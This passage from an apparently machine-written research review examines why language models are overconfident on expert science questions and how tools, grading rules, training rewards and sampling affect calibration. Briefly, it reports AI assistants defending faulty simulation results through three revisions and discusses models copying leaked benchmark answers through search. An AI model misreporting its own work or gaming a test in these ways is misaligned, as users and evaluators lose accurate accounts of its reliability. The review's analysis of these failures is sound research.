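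These comparisons also mix the effect of the tool with the effect of training. On NQ, prompting the model to search raised its confidence by about two points, and the other five came with the extra training. Prompting the model to use code made it much less accurate, so its confidence may have fallen because it was struggling to use Python, not because Python exposed its mistakes. Other small models have similar trouble with tools. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), giving Llama 3.2 a calculator corrected ten wrong answers on a set of arithmetic word problems but made 219 right answers wrong.

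Even after the drop, the model was on average 89% confident in its wrong MATH-500 answers, so most of them would still mislead a user. Search may have reduced the number of confident errors while making the model more confident in those that remained. With trained search, the model got about 57 of every 100 NQ questions wrong, compared with about 85 without tools. Even if it stated at least 80% confidence in all 57, it would have made fewer such errors than before as long as it had been that confident in more than about two-thirds of the original 85. This is likely, given how confident the model already was.

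Better search can improve a model's calibration without making it more cautious. Before Xuan and colleagues added rewards for calibrated confidence, the search-trained model got 34.8% of a set of short factual questions right when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its expected calibration error was 61%. With live web search, it got 76.2% right and its calibration error was 21%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with the web, so the calibration error fell because more of its answers were right.

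None of these questions is expert-level science, and results from a model this small are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The pilot study is evidence that search and code can affect confidence differently, but it is weaker evidence of how large either effect is for a working scientist.

### Theoretical physics with and without tools

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on research-level physics. Each of its 43 problems changes a condition in a published theory, and the model must work out what follows. The problems have 225 parts, and a part counts as right only if its conclusion and every required step are correct. Five models attempted the problems both with and without tools. When given tools, four could run Python, including programs for exact algebra, and could search for and read physics papers. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, used its own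 chat interface instead.

The table shows the number of errors without and with tools. Zhang and colleagues gave each wrong part one main label, and the table omits two of the four labels.

| Model | All errors | Calculation errors | Conceptual errors | Problems fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 → 12 | 9 → 2 | 2 → 4 | 32 → 34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 → 19 | 10 → 6 | 7 → 2 | 24 → 33 |
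| Kimi K2.6 | 82 → 57 | 24 → 19 | 25 → 22 | 10 → 16 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 93 → 59 | 50 → 16 | 26 → 24 | 8 → 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 61 → 70 | 30 → 27 | 10 → 26 | 14 → 13 |

GLM-5.2 made more errors with tools because it answered more questions. Without tools, it gave no final answer to six problems, so their 33 parts did not count as errors. With tools, it answered all six and got 24 parts right and nine wrong. On the other 37 problems, it made 61 errors in each setting. The error rate among answered parts therefore hardly changed, from 32% without tools to 31% with them, but a user would have received nine more wrong results.

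The mix of error types changed more. In the other four models combined, calculation errors fell by 54%, from 93 to 43, while conceptual errors fell by 13%, from 60 to 52. On the 37 problems that GLM-5.2 answered both times, its calculation errors fell from 30 to 24, but its conceptual errors rose from 10 to 23. Running a program can correct a wrong coefficient, but it helps much less when a model has chosen the wrong theory.

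Some calculation errors survived even when the model had software that could have caught them. In one problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to substitute

$$x = T + cC + qQ + cqM$$

into a function $F$ and find the coefficient of $cq$. The correct coefficient is $F'(T)M + F''(T)CQ$, but the model left out the second term. For $F(x) = x^2$, the square of $x$ contains $cq\,(2TM + 2CQ)$, and the model's method would give only $2TM$. An algebra program can expand such expressions exactly. The missing term made three of the problem's four parts wrong.

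Code can also support a true conclusion that the model has not proved. Qwen3.7-Max had to show that a system has at most one solution, given that the product of two functions always exceeds $\eta^2$. It took a positive lower bound for each function and asserted that the product of the bounds also exceeds $\eta^2$, which does not follow. For example, if both functions have a minimum of 2 and $\eta = 1.5$, their product is always at least 4, which exceeds $\eta^2 = 2.25$. But 1 is also a valid lower bound for each function, and the product of those bounds is only 1. The system still has at most one solution, so a numerical test would find no counterexample and would not reveal the gap in the proof.

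It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the tools, because the models also had higher token limits in the tool setting. DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit was 393,216 tokens instead of at most 131,072, and extra reasoning alone could have removed some errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement is also weak evidence because it came from just three problems, on which the model gained ten correct parts. On the other 40 problems, it had a net loss of one. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the models for their confidence, so the comparison does not cover it.

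### Simulations that run on the wrong physics

If code improves calibration through error messages, its value depends on how many mistakes trigger an error message. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a simulation of moving atoms with a time step of 2 femtoseconds. If the step is set to 10 femtoseconds instead, the simulation crashes at once. If it is set to 3, the simulation finishes, but the calculated thermodynamic properties are wrong.

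*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a more serious case. A researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used GPT and Claude models to simulate how graphene grows on copper foil. Methane heats from 300 to 1,273 kelvin as it flows through a tube, and some of it reacts at the foil. Both assistants left the gas density out of the methane transport equation, as if the gas did not expand when heated.

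The effect is easiest to see in one dimension, for steady flow with no diffusion and no reaction. Let $\rho$ be the gas density, $u$ its speed and $Y$ the fraction of its mass that is methane. The correct equation and the faulty one are

$$\frac{d(\rho u Y)}{dx} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d(uY)}{dx} = 0.$$

The same mass of gas passes every point each second, so $\rho u$ is constant. The correct equation therefore makes $Y$ constant, as it should be when nothing uses up the methane. In the faulty equation, $uY$ is constant instead. At nearly constant pressure, heating makes the gas expand by a factor of $1273/300 \approx 4.2$, so it moves 4.2 times as fast and $Y$ must fall to

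$$\frac{300}{1273} \approx 24\%$$

of its value at the inlet. About three-quarters of the methane has disappeared without any reaction. In Chiang and He's simulations, which include diffusion, the false drop left about 27% of the inlet value.

The program solved the faulty equation correctly and reported no error. The result looked reasonable, since a real reaction at the hot foil would also use up methane. Switching off the reaction exposes the fault, because the methane fraction should then be constant along the tube. The researcher needed such a check because the AI's explanations were unreliable. In another part of the model, several mistakes made graphene cover the foil about 200 times too fast. The AI did not find them and defended the results through three revisions by comparing the speeds of reaction and transport, a standard argument in the field.

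When the instructions included four physical requirements from the literature, one of them the correct transport equation, the last stage needed 91% fewer prompts with GPT and 64% fewer with Claude, but both kinds of hidden failure persisted. This is one project by one researcher, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors occur on 220 tasks in MOOSE, the simulation software that Chiang and He also used. For each task, a model wrote an input file from a description of the physics. A program then worked out which equations the file encoded and compared them with an expert's version. The table compares files repaired using only error messages with files repaired using a report of mismatched equations.

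| Model | Files that ran | Ran with wrong physics | Share of running files that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2% → 91.4% | 40.0% → 31.4% | 48% → 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% → 86.8% | 40.0% → 30.0% | 49% → 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.1% → 87.7% | 39.1% → 27.7% | 53% → 32% |

With error messages alone, about half the files that ran were wrong. A file counted as wrong if it scored below 0.85 on a weighted checklist of equation terms, boundary conditions and similar features, so some of the wrong files may have had only a few faults. A file could count as having run if the solver started before the first error appeared, so some of the wrong files may also have failed visibly later.

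Mismatch reports removed about a quarter of the hidden failures. Others remained partly because the program compared each file with the model's own reading of the task. If the model had misunderstood the request, the file could match that reading and still be wrong. Adding MOOSE's official documentation to error-message repair did little, and 38.2% of all cases still ran with the wrong physics.

### Searching a folder of documents

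Search results can rarely be checked with anything like a physical test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, the audit in which 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, tested how models perform as a search gets harder. Its author wrote a set of finance and insurance documents so that the source of every fact was known. The author also wrote 41 questions, each requiring two to five linked facts. One question requires finding which version of a fund's rules applies, the clause that limits the fund's holdings, and the fund's current value.

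Six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, attempted every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. They could search the files and run Python, and had to give an answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they had used. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 89% with only the relevant documents and from 68% to 81% with the full folder. The 120 confident errors come from the full-folder attempts. The total of 167 excludes 14 other wrong answers that had no confidence score.

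GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as confident in the harder search, through the full folder, as when it had only the relevant documents. With only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. With the full folder, it gave 118 answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those averaged 98.4%, and 81.4% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. For the full-folder answers it gave at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 93.5%, and 88.9% of them were right.

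Part of the measured overconfidence came from the grading, as in the physics exams. The grading program could mark "$8.4M" wrong when the answer key had "$8.4 million", and two of the 41 questions contradicted their own source documents. Under a provisional regrading by an AI system, the share of wrong answers at 80% confidence or above fell from 72% to about 50%, so many of the answers originally counted as confident errors were probably right. The audit also can't show whether tools made the models more confident, because no model could answer questions about invented documents without opening them.

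### Wrong and retracted sources

A search can also lead a model to a wrong source. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) tested how AI agents respond to a wrong answer from another agent. Without it, agents that could search but not open pages or run code were 45.5% confident on average and got 32.5% right. When they received the wrong answer before starting, their confidence rose to 69.2%, while their accuracy stayed at about 34%. In another comparison, agents answered before seeing the wrong answer. Those limited to search replaced their own wrong answer with the supplied one in 64 cases, compared with two cases for agents with full tools. These results are exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons, but they suggest that the ability to open and test sources matters more than the ability to search for them.

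In science, a wrong source may be a retracted paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Without web access, the models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. If one paper in 1,000 has been retracted and a model recognises 18% of those, a "not retracted" answer lowers the chance that a paper has been retracted only from 0.10% to about 0.08%. The models probably do even worse on less famous retractions.

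*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, confidently repeating a discredited claim from memory. Search could correct the error if it found the retraction notice. If it found only the original paper, the model would have a citation for the false claim, and readers would find the claim more convincing.

Sound papers can also lead to wrong answers when they don't address the question. In Ai and colleagues' tests of biological claims, giving models five abstracts roughly doubled their wrong verdicts, while a system that searched in several rounds did much better. GeneAgent's database checks seem to have helped only slightly. So the benefit of retrieval on expert questions depends heavily on what the model does after the first search.

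Researchers could measure the effect of retracted papers by asking a model expert questions under four conditions: with no paper, with a sound paper, with a retracted paper, and with the same retracted paper plus its retraction notice. If the model's stated confidence in a false claim rose with the retracted paper and fell with the notice, the main task would be to make sure searches return notices, but if it stayed high even with the notice, better search would not be enough.

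### Humanity's Last Exam with tools

On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), tools raise accuracy much more for some models than for others. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists results that developers reported up to 23 July 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest accuracy, 64.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 64.5%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out too late to be included. The table compares four models' results with tools to their results without tools on the exam organisers' leaderboard in May 2026.

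| Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Calibration error without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 50.2% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 54.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 58.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51.4% | 51% |

The gains range from 5 to 26 points, but they are approximate. The exam's organisers tested the models without tools, and the developers tested them with tools, possibly using different prompts and amounts of reasoning. The gains may also understate how much search can help scientists, because the organisers deleted questions whose answers were easy to find online.

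Zoom AI lists no calibration errors, and even if it did, a lower error could come from higher accuracy alone. Claude Opus 4.7 got 54.7% of its answers right, so if it had stated 100% confidence on every question, its calibration error would be about 45%, slightly below its error without tools.

Search creates another problem for HLE, because copies of the exam are online. Developers mention some kind of filter for most of the systems on Zoom AI's list, but blocking one website would not block every copy. As with memorised questions, a model that copied the answers would look both more accurate and better calibrated.

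The faulty reference answers that Zhai and colleagues corrected can be used to detect whether a model is copying answers it finds through search. A model that works out the answers to those questions should usually disagree with the original key, while one that has found a copy of the key would match it. If search made a model agree more often with the faulty answers, some of its gain on the rest of the exam would probably come from copying too.

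## Explanations of overconfidence and the experiments that test them

Search and code can correct some of a model's errors, but the model is still very confident in the rest. Researchers have looked for the cause of this overconfidence in how exams are graded, in the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, in the chat format itself and in particular parts of the network. Most of their experiments used small models and questions well below research level.

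### Grading that rewards guessing

The best-known explanation starts with pretraining. A model can't work out a birthday it has never seen from other people's birthdays. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a well-calibrated pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get national capitals wrong, because they appear often. A measurement that only one paper reports is probably also rare in the training text, so a model is more likely to get it wrong than a capital.

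Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most exams give it no reason to. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, right-or-wrong grading gives an answer an expected score of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p,$$

while an abstention scores zero. A guess therefore never does worse than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and his co-authors checked, nine use this grading, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to keep the models that guess.

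### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and his co-authors propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, so that answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with a 60% chance of being right would average $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it would average 0.2 points and should answer. Giving 75% credit for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer leads to the same decisions.

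Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and his co-authors argue that each question should state the penalty, because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it isn't given. They also argue that the benchmarks already used in leaderboards should adopt these penalties.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested how grading affects a simple safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, then judged whether their two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The safeguard reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones.

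Whether abstaining raises a model's score depends on the grading. Suppose a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers differ. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right and wrong answers never match, both answers will be right 49% of the time, and the model will abstain on the rest. It makes no errors, but its accuracy falls from 70% to 49%. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, its score per 100 questions rises from 40 to 49. Kalai and colleagues report that stating the scoring rule in the question favoured adopting this safeguard.

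Their experiment shows that ordinary grading can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It does not show that grading made the models overconfident. Testing that would require training the same model under different scoring rules. In OpenAI's summary of the theory, Kalai and colleagues themselves say that evaluations create the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations.

### What the guessing theory leaves unexplained

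Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model answers instead of declining, but not why its stated confidence is 90%. HLE asks for confidence separately, so a model that guesses and states 5% gets the same accuracy as one that guesses and states 95%. This grading incentive also can't explain differences between models that compete on the same leaderboards, such as two with almost the same accuracy on HLE but calibration errors of 20% and 51%.

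Announcing a penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to stop existing models from guessing. The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never abstained, even when a wrong answer lost them 100 points. This fits the idea that training had made them tend to guess. But the prompts gave only the penalty, because the researchers wanted to see whether models would adapt on their own. Kalai and his co-authors propose also stating the confidence threshold for answering, which might work better.

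The penalty's effectiveness also depends on how well the model estimates its chance of being right. If it assigns its answer a 90% chance but the true figure is 40%, it will answer at $t = 0.75$ and lose 1.4 points on average. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, marking every response as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. A derivation that is off by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ would lose as many points as one based on the wrong theory.

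### Training with a reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, came closer to the missing experiment. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with different rewards. One copy earned a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. For another, they also subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence, as in the Brier score:

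$$R = y - (c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model had good reason to be unsure. The table compares the two copies with the original model. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, without squaring.

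| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other question sets: accuracy | Six other question sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

For the copy trained only with right-or-wrong rewards, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100%, as they would if it stated full confidence every time. Its AUROC, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.50, no better than chance. But if the original model was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence already averaged about 93%. So right-or-wrong rewards made an existing problem somewhat worse.

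The Brier term made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, rather than just lowering it, since AUROC rose to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other sets. Most of the improvement came from the reward, because asking the copy trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37% to 34%. In a separate run on mathematics, the Brier term cut calibration error from 26% to 10% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

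One of the six other sets is GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions are the closest this work comes to expert science. The average error across the six sets is still large, at 21%, and Damani and colleagues found that the model could assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

### When a right answer earns no more than a wrong one

Xuan and colleagues point out a weakness in the Brier reward. A right answer with 0% confidence earns $1-(0-1)^2 = 0$, and a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns $0-(0-0)^2 = 0$. A model could therefore avoid losses by giving bad answers and disowning them. Their alternative, the margin-separated reward, is

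$$R = y\,[1+\beta_1(1-(1-c)^2)] - (1-y)\,\beta_2c^2,$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of confidence for right and wrong answers. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. The table shows both rewards, with both weights set to 1.

| Stated confidence | Brier reward, right | Brier reward, wrong | Margin-separated, right | Margin-separated, wrong |
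|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The difference matters most on hard questions. If a model's stated confidence equals its chance of success, $p$, the average Brier reward is $p^2$, so raising $p$ from zero to 10% adds only 0.01. The average margin-separated reward with these weights is $p + p^2$, so the same improvement adds 0.11. The model trained by Damani and his co-authors lost less than one point of accuracy on HotpotQA, but it was getting about 60% of the questions right. The weak incentive might do more harm on research problems that a model seldom solves.

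The margin-separated reward encourages honest confidence only if the two weights are equal. With $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating 67% confidence.

Xuan and colleagues tested their rewards on three Qwen models with three to seven billion parameters, mainly on general-knowledge questions with search but also on mathematics. None of the questions was research-level science. Calibration error fell by up to 68% relative to the baselines and AUROC rose by up to 17%, while accuracy under the margin-separated reward stayed competitive.

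Training on expert science questions would also require an accurate answer key. If a random fifth of the reference answers were wrong, even a model that was always right would get the highest average Brier reward by stating 80% confidence.

### The chat format and the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, increased calibration error more than the chat format did. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a broad academic exam, using the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. The average calibration error was 6% for the pretrained versions and 19% after instruction tuning. Putting the questions in the chat format raised it to 22%.

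Language models' training involves more than right-or-wrong rewards. Sanz-Guerrero et al. cite work suggesting that the programs that score responses during training give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct. They also cite evidence that training on human preferences can make a model give too little weight to alternatives that might be right. Either effect could produce overconfidence without any incentive to guess.

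The researchers then tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a four-option question with one option given as the answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. Every model was more confident in answers presented as its own, but the size of the effect varied widely.

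| How the researchers obtained confidence | Average increase for "own" answers | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is "true" | 15.8 points | 7.0 to 31.2 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 1.5 to 35.4 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 2.5 to 46.1 |

The answers were identical, so differences in difficulty or knowledge can't explain the result. A tendency to agree with users would have made the models more confident in answers shown in user messages, not less. The result also suggests a simple remedy, which is to paste a model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. This reduced the average calibration error by about 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

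However, three-quarters of the answers shown were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Subtracting 18 points from every score would improve it without making right answers easier to tell from wrong ones. The models also had not reasoned their way to the answers presented as their own, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a derivation that a model had written itself. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the effect nearly vanished in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, so it may not be large in the strongest models of late 2026.

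### Attention heads

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of confident errors in attention heads, the network components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models they studied, has 1,024 attention heads.

The researchers sorted a small sample of answers, typically fewer than 50, by whether they were right and whether the model gave them a probability of at least 50%. For each group, they adjusted the strength of every head to find which ones the model needed to produce those answers. They then switched off about six to eight heads, chosen from those that supported confident errors and those that did not support confident right answers.

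The table compares the resulting calibration errors with those from temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. MedMCQA consists of questions from medical entrance exams.

| Model | MMLU: temperature scaling → heads off | MedMCQA: temperature scaling → heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.6% → 6.0% | 5.6% → 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% → 4.9% | 5.6% → 3.7% |
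| Mistral 7B | 9.0% → 8.5% | 6.0% → 3.8% |

The gains were between 0.5 and 2.2 points, and some were within the reported variation. For example, Gemma gained 1.8 points on MedMCQA, where the variation was ±2.6. Accuracy stayed about the same.

A further test casts doubt on the idea that particular heads cause confident errors. When Ren and colleagues switched off only the heads that supported confident errors, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and its calibration error rose to 47%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did about as much damage. The model therefore seems to need the heads behind confident errors to answer questions at all.

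The five question sets cover general knowledge, medicine and basic science. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to an answer letter, rather than a figure it states. The results do not cover expert science, where a confident error may develop over pages of derivation.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, a user might estimate its confidence another way. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of estimating confidence on 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions. The responses came from open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The seven question sets ranged from school arithmetic to GPQA and SciBench, whose problems require several equations.

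- The model states the probability that its answer is right.
- The model judges its answer true or false, and the probability of the word "true" serves as confidence.
- A program combines the probabilities of the tokens in the response, after allowing for alternatives with the same meaning.
- The model answers ten times, and the share of matching answers serves as confidence.

Only agreement among repeated answers was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and showed no relationship with accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. It was somewhat more informative in OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models, especially on GPQA and SciBench.

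The token-probability method in the comparison multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which penalizes long answers. A response of 1,000 tokens at 99.9% each would score 37%, and one of 4,000 tokens would score 2%, although the extra length may only mean that the response includes more working. Using only the final answer's probability avoids this problem, but the model has often settled on an answer by then. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral settled on an option early and gave it nearly all the probability, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 continued to compare alternatives and kept more useful probabilities.

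Badly calibrated token probabilities can still help to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. In Damani et al.'s HotpotQA test, the probability of the answer's tokens had a calibration error of 36% but an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 from the Brier-trained model's stated confidence. On the other six datasets, token probability had the lower AUROC, at 0.60 against 0.68 for stated confidence.

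The good calibration of agreement may not carry over to open research questions. On the multiple-choice sets, the models judged each option separately and most options were wrong, so part of the good calibration may come from consistently rejecting poor options, which open questions do not provide.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested models that mark students' answers, and also found that agreement between repeated judgements did little to separate good judgements from bad ones. All five judgements matched in 89.5% of cases, giving a confidence of 100%. The stated confidence of gpt-oss-120b had the lowest average calibration error, 10%.

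Agreement measures how often a model repeats an answer when asked the same question, not how often that answer is right. It detects errors well when a model that lacks the answer guesses differently each time, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls confabulation. It fails when the model repeats a wrong answer because it has learned something false or always overlooks the same condition.

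Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gets 60 right every time and gives the same wrong answer every time on 15. On the other 25, its most common answer is wrong and appears three times out of ten. Low agreement clearly identifies those 25, and agreement has a respectable AUROC of 0.81. But the 15 repeated mistakes have 100% agreement, just like the 60 right answers, and asking each question 1,000 times instead of ten would not separate the two groups.

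GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated error with the symmetry factors was of this kind. Repeating the question is less likely to expose such an error than asking for the same result by a different method or testing it in a special case with a known answer.
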